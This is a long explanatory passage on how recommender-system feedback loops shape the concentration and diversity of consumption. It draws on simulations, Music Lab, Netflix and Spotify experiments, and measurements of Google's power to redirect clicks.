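These results depend on a recommender that always recommends the leading product. In *The Limits of Popularity-Based Recommendations, and the Role of Social Ties*, Bressan, Leucci and colleagues (2016) instead modelled customers who follow a recommendation by copying a random past purchase by someone else, so a product with 70% of past sales gets 70% of the recommendations. Suppose that without recommendations half the customers would choose A 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and that everyone follows recommendations half the time. If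 all customers buy equally often and copy one another at random, their formula predicts that the two groups will choose A about 70% and 30% of the time. The groups become more alike and each person's purchases more evenly split, but A still has exactly half the market.

In this version of the model, total market shares stay the same at any adoption rate below 1. Heavy reliance on recommendations concentrates demand only if the recommendations are lopsided, as they would be if everyone copied one influential person. At an adoption rate of 0.5, that person's tastes would determine half of what everyone else bought. Bressan and colleagues also ran the model on real social networks and found that their structure prevented large distortions, even though some members were very influential.

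### More variety for each shopper, less for the shop

Fleder and Hosanagar also simulated a larger shop with 50 customers and 50 products. They placed both on a map, where customers prefer nearby products but know about only some of the products. A recommendation makes the customer aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it. The basic recommender finds customers with similar purchases and suggests what those customers bought most. A second version ranks products lower if they are popular with everyone, on the theory that customers will find those anyway.

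| | Gini coefficient of sales | Products known per person | Different products bought per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.72 | 5.98 | 1.67 |
| Basic recommender | 0.81 | 6.33 | 1.47 |
| Recommender that marks down popular products | 0.74 | 6.79 | 1.83 |

When the recommender ranked popular products lower, customers discovered new products but tended to discover the same ones, a result called the diversity paradox. With the basic recommender, customers learned of more products but bought fewer different ones, so the paradox didn't appear in purchases.

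Whether a recommender made sales more or less concentrated depended on what it replaced and how persuasive its recommendations were. A list of the five bestsellers gave a Gini coefficient of 0.85, so replacing that list with either recommender would have spread the shop's sales more evenly. When recommendations only made customers aware that a product existed, the version that penalized popular products lowered the Gini coefficient by 1.4%.

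### Loops in which reliance stays fixed

Later simulations focused more on retraining and less on how often people follow recommendations. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users under six recommenders, including a random one and an "ideal" one that had exact data on how much each user would enjoy each item. They mixed new items into every list in the same way for all six, to represent browsing elsewhere.

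Even the ideal recommender makes people's choices somewhat alike, because some people have similar tastes. The researchers therefore measured how much more alike users' choices became than under ideal recommendations. When they trained each system only once, this excess similarity soon faded. When they retrained the systems at every step, it kept growing for all but the random recommender, without a corresponding gain in users' enjoyment. The users who enjoyed their items least, relative to the ideal, had generally become most like their nearest match.

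The recommender with perfect knowledge homogenised users less than the systems that had to learn from clicks, which is evidence that better recommendations don't necessarily make people more alike. Similarity and concentration also don't always rise together. Matrix factorisation and a system that matched items to users by their attributes made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation produced more unequal consumption.

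Retraining can also make a recommender less accurate. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2022) simulated 4,000 users and 200 items. When the system always recommended the item it expected a user to like most, the same item could be popular in one run and unpopular in another. Recommending a random item some of the time made popularity more stable and predictions more accurate, because the system gathered data it would otherwise have missed.

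In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started with a million real film ratings from 6,040 users. Over 20 rounds, they added films from each user's recommended list to that user's history and retrained three algorithms. With all three, the recommended films became more popular on average, and fewer different films appeared across all users' lists.

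The formula Mansoury and colleagues give for this growth suggests that, within one round, popularity bias would grow in proportion to the adoption rate. If a log of D ratings gains K new ones from recommendations, and the recommended films are more popular than the log's average by θ, the log's average popularity rises by Kθ/(D + K). With 1,000 ratings in the log, 100 new ones and a θ of 50, it rises by about 4.5. If only 20 of the new ratings came from recommendations and the other 80 matched the log's average, it would rise by about 0.9. The researchers did not test this, because every film their users added came from the recommendation list.

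Mansoury and colleagues found that the loop affected men and women unequally. Men supplied about 75% of the ratings, and women's recorded histories moved further than men's from where they had started, towards the initial average for all users. They note that this was a change in how the system represented users' tastes, not in the tastes themselves.

### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

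*The Diversity Paradox revisited* combines regular retraining with an adoption rate that the researchers control. After removing people with gaps in their records, they had 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 Last.fm listeners. The listeners chose among 9,254 artists. The shoppers chose among 1,448 items, which appear to be product categories such as coffee, not individual products. The simulation works as follows:

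1. The researchers use six months of real data to set up each algorithm: four months to train it, one to tune it and one to test its accuracy.
2. On each simulated day, the people who were active on that day in the real data make as many choices as they really made.
3. For each choice, a person follows the recommender with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, depending on the run. Someone who follows it picks from a personal top 20, with higher-scoring items more likely.
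4. Otherwise, the person chooses unaided.
5. At the end of each month, the researchers retrain the algorithm on a log that includes the simulated choices. They also update the rule for unaided choices.

The loop runs for 24 months, and the researchers repeated each combination of algorithm, dataset and adoption rate five times.

A person who chooses unaided draws from a list of candidates. Forty percent of the candidates are items popular with everyone, 40% are that person's own most frequent choices, and 20% are random items they have never tried. Each candidate has an appeal of

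V = c + G log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + noise,

where s is the item's popularity, G is the Gini coefficient of the person's own consumption, λ sets a bonus for rare items, and c is the person's average number of interactions. The chance of choosing an item is proportional to e^(V/τ), where a higher τ makes the person more exploratory.

c is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect the choice. The rest of the formula doesn't measure how well an item suits the person. A jazz fan favours jazz only because jazz artists fill the 40% of the list that comes from past listening.

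The formula also favours popular items more strongly for people whose consumption is already concentrated. With τ = 1, and leaving out the rarity bonus and the noise, an item with 99 past purchases is about three times as likely to be chosen as one with 9 if G is 0.5, and about six times as likely if G is 0.8. The simulated users therefore have a feedback loop even without a recommender.

### What happened as people followed more recommendations

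The researchers compared the two services after 24 months at each adoption rate. They measured how evenly each person spread their consumption, how evenly total demand was spread, and how similar people's consumption was. Similarity between two people is the number of items both have consumed divided by the number either has consumed. Two shoppers who have each bought ten items, with four in common, score 4/16, or 0.25.

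| Change as adoption rises from 0 to 1 | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Evenness of each person's consumption | Changes little, and improves under some algorithms | Improves sharply under every algorithm |
| Collective Gini coefficient | Generally rises, from 0.71 to 0.95 under SpectralCF | Changes little, and is often highest at intermediate rates |
| Average similarity between people | More than doubles under SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR | Rises by about 15% at most, and falls slightly under ItemKNN |

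On Amazon, SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2 concentrated demand most. SpectralCF uses broad patterns in the network that links people to items. BPR learns to rank the items a person chose above those they didn't, and DCN-V2 combines consumption records with details about the people and items. When the adoption rate under SpectralCF rose from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee grew by 36%. Purchases of every other item in the researchers' illustrative sample fell, including an 86% drop for electrical outlets.

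Similarity under these three algorithms rose more than proportionally with adoption. One likely reason is that recommendations push two people towards the same item only if both follow them. If each person follows 20% of the time, both follow in 4% of pairs of choices. If each follows 80% of the time, both follow in 64%, so quadrupling adoption makes this 16 times as common. A larger mediated share can therefore increase homogenisation disproportionately even when the effect per exposure stays fixed, as it does in this simulation.

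That didn't happen on Last.fm, where the catalogue was much larger and users' listening overlapped less from the start. The most popular music gained plays mainly from people who already listened to it and attracted almost no new listeners.

The improvement in individual evenness on Last.fm also needs careful interpretation, because the individual Gini coefficient counts only items a person has consumed at least once. Someone who plays two artists equally often scores 0, and so does someone who plays 200 equally often. The researchers concluded that under SpectralCF, listeners were spreading their plays more evenly over artists they already knew, not exploring new ones. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to past choices, did bring new listeners to obscure music.

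### Variety also falls without a recommender

At a fixed adoption rate, however, individual consumption became steadily less even from month to month on both services. Higher adoption rates made consumption more even near the start, but evenness then declined in much the same way. The researchers conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is "illusory", and that the diversity paradox arises largely from comparing adoption rates only at the end of the simulation.

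Comparing adoption rates at the same date isolates the effect of following recommendations, because everything else is the same. A fall over time could have other causes. The researchers report that individual variety fell at every adoption rate they tested, including 0. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes a rate of 0 as the user model running without any influence from the recommender. If variety falls at that rate too, the recommender can't be the cause of that fall.

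An obvious alternative explanation is the user model, in which people keep returning to their own past favourites and lean more towards popular items as their consumption becomes more concentrated. The measure may also contribute. Suppose a shopper buys coffee every month, along with one item they have never bought before. After one month, they have bought two items once each, and their Gini coefficient is 0. After 12 months, it is 0.42, and after 24 months, 0.46. The coefficient rises because the coffee purchases accumulate, even though the shopper's habits haven't changed and they keep trying new things. This would affect the monthly results if they cover each person's whole history to date, as the definition suggests.

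The concentration of total demand on Amazon is easier to attribute to the recommender, because how often people followed recommendations affected both the starting level of concentration and how it changed over time. When people followed more recommendations, concentration rose faster at first, then the rise slowed. Concentration seemed to be approaching a ceiling, unlike the drift in some single-user models, which continues without limit.

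*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) avoids part of the problem with unaided choices by using records of where residents really went. It simulates recommendations for places to eat, and a resident who ignores the recommender makes the visit in the record, so an adoption rate of 0 reproduces real behaviour instead of a model of it. But the recorded visits can't respond to the simulation. If recommendations introduced someone to a new restaurant, their later unaided visits would still follow the original record.

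Real records don't show how people behave without recommendations either. The Amazon shoppers in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* made their original purchases on a site that was already recommending products to them.

### The most accurate algorithms were not the worst

The researchers tested each algorithm's accuracy on real purchases before the simulated loop began. In the table, NDCG is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the items a person goes on to buy are nearer the top of the algorithm's list. Recall is the fraction of those items that appear in the top ten. Coverage is the fraction of the catalogue that the algorithm recommends to at least one person.

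| Algorithm on Amazon | NDCG | Recall | Coverage | Among the three that concentrated demand most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGL | 0.36 | 28% | 71% | No |
| NeuMF | 0.30 | 29% | 41% | No |
| BPR | 0.25 | 24% | 7% | Yes |
| NGCF | 0.23 | 23% | 39% | No |
| SpectralCF | 0.20 | 20% | 2% | Yes |
| DCN-V2 | 0.17 | 18% | 4% | Yes |
| ItemKNN | 0.12 | 11% | 61% | No |
| DeepFM | 0.11 | 12% | 56% | No |

The paper names SGL, NeuMF and NGCF as the most accurate on Amazon, although BPR beats NGCF on both NDCG and recall. The three algorithms that concentrated demand most included neither the two clear leaders in accuracy, SGL and NeuMF, nor the two least accurate. Coverage, the number of different items recommended across all shoppers, separates those three from the other five much better than accuracy does. SpectralCF recommended only about 25 of the 1,448 items, DCN-V2 about 60 and BPR about 108, while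 each of the other five recommended more than 500.

If people choose only from lists made up of the same 25 items, demand will concentrate on those items. An algorithm can cause this without being especially accurate. Popular items are a safe guess for almost anyone, so a system can predict reasonably well without learning much about individuals. A system that predicts better may do so by learning how people's tastes differ, which spreads its recommendations over more items.

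The earlier version of the study, which used seven recommenders and a larger group of Amazon shoppers, supports the same conclusion. At full adoption, the most accurate algorithm, NeuMF, kept total demand about as diverse as with no recommender and reduced similarity between shoppers by 33%. LightGCN, which ranked fourth in accuracy, recommended only the 20 most popular items and increased similarity by 110%. ItemKNN was the least accurate of the personalised systems, but it also made shoppers slightly less alike.

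These results don't isolate accuracy as a cause, because the algorithms differ in many other ways and the researchers didn't improve one algorithm while holding its other features fixed. The same algorithm can also behave differently with other data. BPR concentrated demand sharply on Amazon but not on Last.fm, where it had the highest NDCG of the eight algorithms. In the earlier version, BPR and SpectralCF increased similarity among Amazon shoppers only moderately. The two versions included different shoppers and retrained on different stretches of history, and Barlacchi and colleagues say the frequency of retraining probably matters too.

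The adoption rate and the algorithm also can't be ranked as separate causes, because the effect of each depends on the other. At an adoption rate of 0, nobody follows the recommendations, so all eight algorithms must give the same result apart from chance. At a rate of 1, the choice between SpectralCF and ItemKNN makes a large difference on Amazon. A higher adoption rate increases an algorithm's effect on the market, whether the algorithm concentrates demand or spreads it.

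### Better recommendations get followed more often

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* fixes the adoption rate in advance, so simulated shoppers follow a poor recommender as often as a good one. Real shoppers would probably ignore many suggestions from a system that offered everyone the same 25 items. The simulation may therefore exaggerate how much a crude recommender concentrates demand. It also leaves out the possibility that a more accurate recommender could increase concentration because people follow it more often.

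In Fleder and Hosanagar's shop, customers could turn recommendations down. A system that recommended the single best-selling product to everybody led to the same sales concentration as the basic personalised recommender, with a Gini coefficient of 0.81. The personalised system's suggestions were more varied, but customers accepted them more often because it suggested products that were popular among similar customers, while one product can't suit everyone. Better prediction can thus increase mediated share by making people more likely to accept recommendations.

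Growth in mediated share can also change when a recommender influences people. In another test, Fleder and Hosanagar gave simulated customers a strong desire for variety. The recommender that ranked products lower for being popular then reduced the Gini coefficient by 0.03, whereas it had raised it by 0.02 with ordinary customers. Fleder and Hosanagar suggest that such a system could spread sales more evenly if people consulted it only when they wanted something new. Once recommendations accompany every visit to a shop, news site or radio service, they also influence people who aren't looking for variety, and the same system concentrates sales.

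## Music Lab and Netflix: popularity with and without a good model

In a simulation, the researcher decides how strongly people respond to recommendations. Music Lab, an online experiment from 2004 and 2005, measured this response in real listeners by showing them how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site had no model of anyone's tastes. Research at Netflix, by contrast, compares a sophisticated personalised recommender with cruder ones on the same service. The results suggest that ranking by raw popularity can concentrate demand more than accurate personalisation does. If so, a better model reduces that concentration.

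### Eight copies of one music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested whether the same songs would become hits each time if their popularity developed separately in several groups of people. They built a website where 14,341 participants, most of them young Americans, could play and download 48 songs. Neither a college-radio DJ nor the music editor of a teen website recognised any of the bands.

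The site sent a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs, in random order. It sent a tenth to each of eight "worlds", where participants also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. After playing a song, participants rated it from one to five stars and then chose whether to download it. The worlds had the same songs and the same kinds of people, so lasting differences between them came from chance and people's responses to the counts. Every choice in a world went through one menu, so the mediated share was fixed at 100%.

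The researchers ran this design twice, with about 700 people per world each time. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant, so the counts were the only guide to popularity. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. This amounts to a crude recommender, the kind that ranked songs A and B. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give these figures for the worlds:

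| | Counts shown, random order | Counts shown, ranked by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a participant played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a participant played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads, lowest to highest world | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, which had a Gini coefficient of 0.19 in the second experiment. Every world in the second experiment was more unequal than any world in the first.

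The first experiment isolates the effect of seeing the counts. The second adds the effect of position, so we can't tell how many people played the top song because they trusted its count and how many because it was at the top. The participants also differed somewhat (36% were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second), though Salganik and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

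Success was also less predictable when people could see the counts. The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, so a song with 6% in one world and 2% in another would score four percentage points. In both experiments, the worlds differed from each other more than random halves of the independent group did. Ranking the songs by downloads raised unpredictability by about 50% compared with showing the counts alone, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

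### How much the songs themselves mattered

The independent group's downloads measure how appealing each song was when nobody could see what others had chosen. On average across the eight worlds, more appealing songs did better. In any single world, the most appealing songs seldom did badly and the least appealing seldom became hits, but the songs in between could end up almost anywhere in the popularity ranking.

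Ranking songs by downloads affected how big the hits were more than which songs tended to become hits. Songs' average ranks across the eight worlds correlated at 0.93 between the first and second experiments. Luck mattered a great deal within each world, but much of it cancelled out in the average. A real market runs only once, so there are no other runs to average over.

Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 mostly older participants, in two worlds and an independent group. Downloads were about as unequal as before, but the two worlds differed less from each other. The researchers suspect the worlds were more alike because participants in them played an average of 7.2 songs each instead of 3.5, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. If so, wide sampling by listeners would have the same effect as exploration by a recommender.

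The counts seem to have worked mainly by directing attention. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the original data by splitting each choice into two steps, playing a song and then downloading it, and found that social influence mattered only for playing. On this account, the loop made some songs popular without making anyone like them more, so Music Lab is evidence of popularity bias and not of a preference shift.

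This also helps explain why people use a popularity ranking. In the experiment with older participants, those who saw the ranking downloaded 19% of the songs they played, compared with 14% in the independent group. The ranking probably led them to songs they were more likely to want. Salganik and Watts see a paradox in this, because the counts carry useful information, but once people act on them, later counts are a weaker measure of what people would have chosen independently.

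*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, tested what happens when download counts are false. The researchers inverted the popularity order, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The market didn't settle into the inverted order, partly because the best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall. A popularity loop can therefore correct some large errors, but it can preserve many others, and listeners are worse off in the meantime.

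### Netflix with a cruder recommender

Everyone in a Music Lab world saw the same counts, so an early lead influenced all later visitors in the same direction. Netflix gives each user a different homepage, and about 80% of viewing comes from its recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimated what would happen if Netflix kept the same users, catalogue and number of recommendations but used a cruder method to choose the titles.

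They used 35 days of viewing by about two million users in the United States, who had roughly 7,000 titles to choose from. In their model, a user either watches one title on a given day or watches nothing. Title j has a value vⱼ, which is the match between the title and the user's current tastes plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears on the homepage. The chance that the user watches title j is

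e^(vⱼ) / (1 + Σ e^(vₖ)),

where the sum covers the whole catalogue and the 1 represents watching nothing. The model infers tastes from the sequence of titles a user has watched.

The bonus is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to watch them anyway. The researchers compared users who were similar in the data available to the recommender but saw different recommendations. Recommendations differed partly because the system shows some titles at random to gather data about them.

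To check the model, the researchers ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of everything else. The titles that appeared less often lost viewing, and the researchers measured how much of it went to each of the other titles and how much was not replaced by other viewing. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured results.

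The researchers used the model to simulate three replacements for the current system. One recommended titles at random, one gave everyone the most-watched titles, and one used matrix factorisation, the approach Netflix had used about ten years earlier.

| Replacement | Engagement | Gini coefficient | Herfindahl–Hirschman index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −0.7% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | −0.1% | +42.5% |
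| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +1.1% | +37.5% |

Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing, so ten equally popular titles give 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally popular titles that would produce the same concentration. A 42.5% rise in the index reduces that number by about 30%.

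The Gini coefficient barely changed because most of a large catalogue gets very little viewing under any system. If 100 of 7,000 titles share all the viewing equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.986 and the HHI is 0.0100. If only 70 titles share it, the Gini coefficient rises by 0.4% to 0.990, while the HHI rises by 43%. Someone who looked only at the Gini column would wrongly conclude that a popularity ranking has little effect on concentration.

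The HHI column supports the idea that a better model can reduce popularity bias. Replacing the current system with random recommendations would make viewing only 2.5% less concentrated, so by this estimate the current system adds little concentration. A popularity ranking would add a lot and also leave more people watching nothing.

Matrix factorisation is personalised, but it would concentrate viewing almost as much as the popularity ranking. Personalisation evidently isn't enough to spread viewing out unless the model is good at telling people's tastes apart, as results from some of the simulated Amazon recommenders also suggested. But Zielnicki and colleagues used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorisation, so their figures may exaggerate how much the real system has improved.

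These are also predictions from a model, not measurements from an actual change to Netflix's recommender. The validation experiment changed the mix of recommendations about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, but giving everyone the same list would be a far bigger change. The simulation also leaves out the feedback loop. A popularity list that kept updating as people responded to it, as Music Lab's did, might concentrate viewing further.

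Five of the six researchers worked at Netflix and held a financial stake in the company, and the sixth, Guy Aridor, was a paid contractor. Netflix would welcome their finding that its system is good for both engagement and variety, and outsiders don't have the data to repeat the analysis.

### Targeting and mere exposure

A recommendation could raise viewing just by putting a title in front of people, in which case it would hardly matter who saw it. For each title, Zielnicki and colleagues compared the probability that a user who gets the recommendation watches it with the probability that an average user would watch it without the recommendation. They divided the gap between the two probabilities into three parts.

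An example with invented numbers, chosen to come close to their results, shows how this works. Suppose that on a given day:

- 1 in 1,000 average users would watch a certain documentary without a recommendation.
- 3 in 1,000 average users would watch it if Netflix recommended it to them.
- 16 in 1,000 of the users Netflix picks for the recommendation would watch it even without one.
- 30 in 1,000 of those users watch it with the recommendation.

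The total gap is 30 − 1 = 29 viewers per thousand. Selection accounts for 15, because the chosen users were already that much more likely to watch than average users. Exposure accounts for 2, the number of viewers the recommendation would add among average users. Targeting accounts for the remaining 12, because the recommendation adds 14 viewers among the chosen users, 12 more than it would among average users.

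For a typical recommended title, Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51.3% of the gap to selection, 6.8% to exposure and 41.9% to targeting. The selection share comes from people who would have watched anyway, so the recommendation didn't cause it. Targeting accounts for about 86% of what the recommendation did cause. Under matrix factorisation, exposure matters nearly as much as selection or targeting.

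The effect of each exposure therefore depends on the quality of the model. The same homepage slot produces far more viewing when the system fills it with a title that suits the user. According to the estimates, moderately popular titles gain the most from targeting. Nearly everyone already knows about the most popular titles, and the least popular may appeal to too few users for the system to identify them.

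### Two months of improvements

A later experiment compared versions of a recommender directly instead of modelling what a different one would do. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. Some kept a frozen version of the recommender, while others received every improvement Netflix released during that time. All six researchers worked at Netflix.

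They explain the expected effect with a simple model in which the recommender tries to recommend each user's favourite title, but recommends a very popular one when it lacks evidence. Suppose half of users would most enjoy a superstar title, 40% a moderately popular one and 10% a niche one. If the recommender correctly identifies half of the moderately popular favourites and a tenth of the niche ones, superstars get 50% + 20% + 9% = 79% of recommendations. If better technology raises those success rates to 60% and 12%, the superstars' share falls to 74.8%. Almost all of the lost share goes to moderately popular titles, which have a sizeable audience and enough data for the system to identify it.

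The results followed this pattern. Recommendations and viewing both moved away from the top 5% of titles, mainly towards the next 45%, with little change for the less popular half of the catalogue.

| Outcome | Change with the improved recommender |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (HHI) | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays (HHI) | −1.2% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Different titles played per user | +1.2% |
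| Share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

Concentration fell much less in plays than in recommendations, presumably because people also search, return to unfinished shows and ignore suggestions. The last row supports the point from Fleder and Hosanagar's simulated shop that people follow better recommendations more often. Here, viewing was less concentrated when recommendations were better and people relied on them more.

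The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of accuracy. Some of the changes altered the ranking objective by adjusting the weight given to actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, though Aridor and colleagues say that none targeted titles by popularity. The improvements were also small and made to a mature system, and the researchers don't expect moderately popular titles to gain most at every stage of a recommender's development. A much weaker system might still be learning to match people with the hits.

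It is less clear whether users liked what they watched any better. They finished more titles and gave more positive ratings in total, but they gave a thumbs-up to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played. The researchers think this may be because the improved system led people to try extra titles they cared less about.

### Podcasts and online shopping

If better targeting reduces popularity bias in general, it should also do so outside Netflix. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, they all saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". In the control group, these were the most popular podcasts among people of the subscriber's age group, gender and country. In the treatment group, a neural network chose them using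 each subscriber's music listening.

Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%. It also increased the variety of listening across users by 5.96%, which agrees with the Netflix results. But among people who played at least one podcast, the variety of each person's listening was 11.51% lower.

The researchers measured individual variety with Shannon entropy, −Σ s ln(s), where s is the share of a person's streams in each of 13 categories. Someone who plays only comedy scores 0, and someone who splits their time equally between comedy and sport scores 0.69. Holtz and colleagues warn that the fall in individual variety isn't a causal estimate, because the treatment changed who was listening. The personalised shelf brought in people who wouldn't otherwise have played any podcasts, and these newcomers played about 1.5 each. If each newcomer had tried one podcast in one category, adding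 13 of them for every 100 existing listeners would have lowered the average by 11.5%, even if nobody's listening had become narrower.

The experiment also measured variety in categories, not in individual shows, so a listener who moved from one hit comedy podcast to five obscure ones would show no change. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about blockbusters than the Netflix one. Spotify fixed the recommendations in advance and removed the shelf once someone had played or followed a podcast, so the experiment tested personalisation without a feedback loop.

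In a later version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues report that the effects faded quickly once the experiment ended. The recommendations had changed what people played, including in parts of the app that the experiment didn't alter, but apparently had no lasting effect on what they wanted.

Holtz and colleagues summarise other research on Spotify that followed listeners without randomly assigning them to different systems. People listened to more varied music when they chose it themselves than when they followed algorithmic recommendations, and those who broadened their listening over time did so by relying less on the algorithm. This fits the idea that personalisation narrows each person's listening, but it could also mean that people search for themselves when they are already in the mood for something different.

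A field experiment in online retail by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) found the opposite of the podcast experiment. Introducing a recommender left the variety of each shopper's choices unchanged or increased it, while variety across all shoppers fell. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the two experiments used different algorithms, settings and measures of diversity.

The comparison groups differed too. Spotify's personalised shelf replaced a list of popular podcasts, whereas Lee and Hosanagar measured the effect of adding a recommender. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulated shop, the same recommender concentrated sales when the shop had no recommender before, but would have spread them more evenly if it had replaced a bestseller list.

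## Google and Bing: measuring how far a search engine can redirect clicks

The Netflix and Spotify experiments compared better and worse recommendations within a single service, so they can't show whether a large service distorts choices more than a small one that ranks things the same way. Performative power, a measure from computer science, accounts for both how many people a firm reaches and how strongly each of them responds. Its most detailed application is to web search, where moving Google's first result down one place reduced that result's clicks by more than 40%.

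Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined the measure as the largest average change in a population's behaviour that a firm can cause by changing its algorithm. For a population of N people, the formula is

P = sup (1/N) Σ E[dist(z(u), zᶠ(u))].

Here z(u) is what person u does now, and zᶠ(u) is what they would do if the firm made change f. The investigator chooses dist, a measure of how different the two are, and E is the average over chance. The sum covers everyone in the population, and "sup" is the largest effect over all the changes f the firm could make.

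On the site with songs A and B, 60 of 100 visitors play A because it is at the top of the list. If the only change the site can make is to show A alone, the other 40 would switch to A, so P is 40/100, or 0.4. If we also count 900 people who never use the site, P falls to 40/1,000, or 0.04. Mediated share therefore affects P through the choice of which people to count.

The measured effect of any one change is a lower bound on P, because other changes available to the firm might have a larger effect. The investigator doesn't need to know the firm's aims, prices or competitors.

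The formula averages how much people change, regardless of direction, so a firm can have a lot of performative power without concentrating demand or making people more alike.

### Learning and steering

The measure grew out of performative prediction, a framework that Juan Perdomo and colleagues proposed in 2020 for predictions that affect what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. A video site that predicts someone will like a video shows it prominently, which makes the person more likely to watch it. A navigation app that forecasts light traffic on a road attracts drivers to it, which makes the forecast less accurate.

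When predictions have such effects, a firm can reduce its errors in two ways. It can learn, which means fitting its model better to people's current behaviour, or it can steer, which means changing their behaviour into something easier to predict. The error after launching a new model is the sum of two parts:

error after launch = error on current data + change in error because the model changed the data.

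Learning reduces the first part, and steering reduces the second. Suppose the music site predicts that every visitor will play song A, but 40% play song B. If the site stops showing B, its prediction is always right, although it has learned nothing about anyone's taste. Now suppose it makes the same prediction for all 1,000 people, including the 900 who don't use the site and split evenly between the songs. Hiding B then reduces its error only from 49% to 45%.

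Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that ordinary training on past data produces an error at most 4LP above the lowest that any model could achieve after launch, where L measures how sharply the error responds to changes in the data. If P is close to zero, the firm gains almost nothing from steering. The bound limits the incentive that Krueger and colleagues described, in which a recommender scores better by making its users more predictable. In this framework, a small firm with an excellent model has good reason to study its users but little to gain from trying to change them. The theorem gives only a maximum, so a powerful firm might also gain little from steering.

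### Monopolies, competitors and the option of leaving

How much power a firm gets from its market share depends on how users respond. Hardt and colleagues start with a market of equal firms in which each person picks one at random. With ten firms, a change by one reaches a tenth of the population, so each firm has a tenth of a monopoly's power. If all ten made the same change, together they would have as much power as a monopoly.

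In the second model, people adapt to satisfy a firm's algorithm, as video makers might to win promotion. If promotion is worth £100 to a video maker who could earn £70 elsewhere, they will spend up to £30 changing their videos to qualify. The firm's power comes from this £30 advantage over the alternative, so even a monopoly would have no power without it.

Personalisation increases a firm's power in this model. A single rule for everyone, such as a minimum length of ten minutes, has no effect on video makers who already meet it or on those who would decide it's not worth meeting. With a separate rule for each video maker, the firm could push every one of them to their limit. That requires detailed knowledge of individuals, so a better model of each video maker could increase the firm's power even if its share didn't grow.

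When two firms offer the same service and every user goes to whichever treats them better, competition leaves neither firm, in equilibrium, with any power it can use without losing money. This resembles Bertrand competition, an economic model in which two sellers of identical goods are enough to push the price down to cost.

Two equal firms each have half a monopoly's power if people choose between them at random, but none if people leave for a better offer. Their market shares are the same in both cases, so Hardt and colleagues consider market share a poor proxy for power, especially online, where opening an account is usually free and many account holders are inactive.

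### A browser extension that rearranged search results

Hardt and colleagues made a first estimate of P from real data using a 2015 study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Showing an advert in the first slot instead of the second added 0.0048 clicks per showing, so P was at least 0.0048. An advert in the second slot got only about 0.023 clicks per showing, so the move increased its clicks by 21%.

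A legal dispute prompted a more direct test. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service. Google had demoted rival services in its search results and displayed its own in eye-catching boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the ruling against Google in 2024.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the effect of such changes without Google's cooperation. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that could rearrange search pages in about 40 milliseconds, before they appeared. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to swap two of the results, hide adverts and shopping boxes, do both, or leave the page alone. Over five months from September 2023, it recorded about 57,000 searches with at least one click. The researchers analysed 45,625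 of these, after dropping each participant's first four days and any pages the extension couldn't read reliably.

| Change on Google | Searches covered | Clicks lost by the affected result |
|---|---|---|
| First result moves to second place | All | 42–44% |
| First result moves to third place | All | More than 50% |
| Second result moves to third place | All | 39% |
| Shopping box appears | Those with a shopping box | 23% |
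| Shopping box and adverts appear | Those with a shopping box | 44% |
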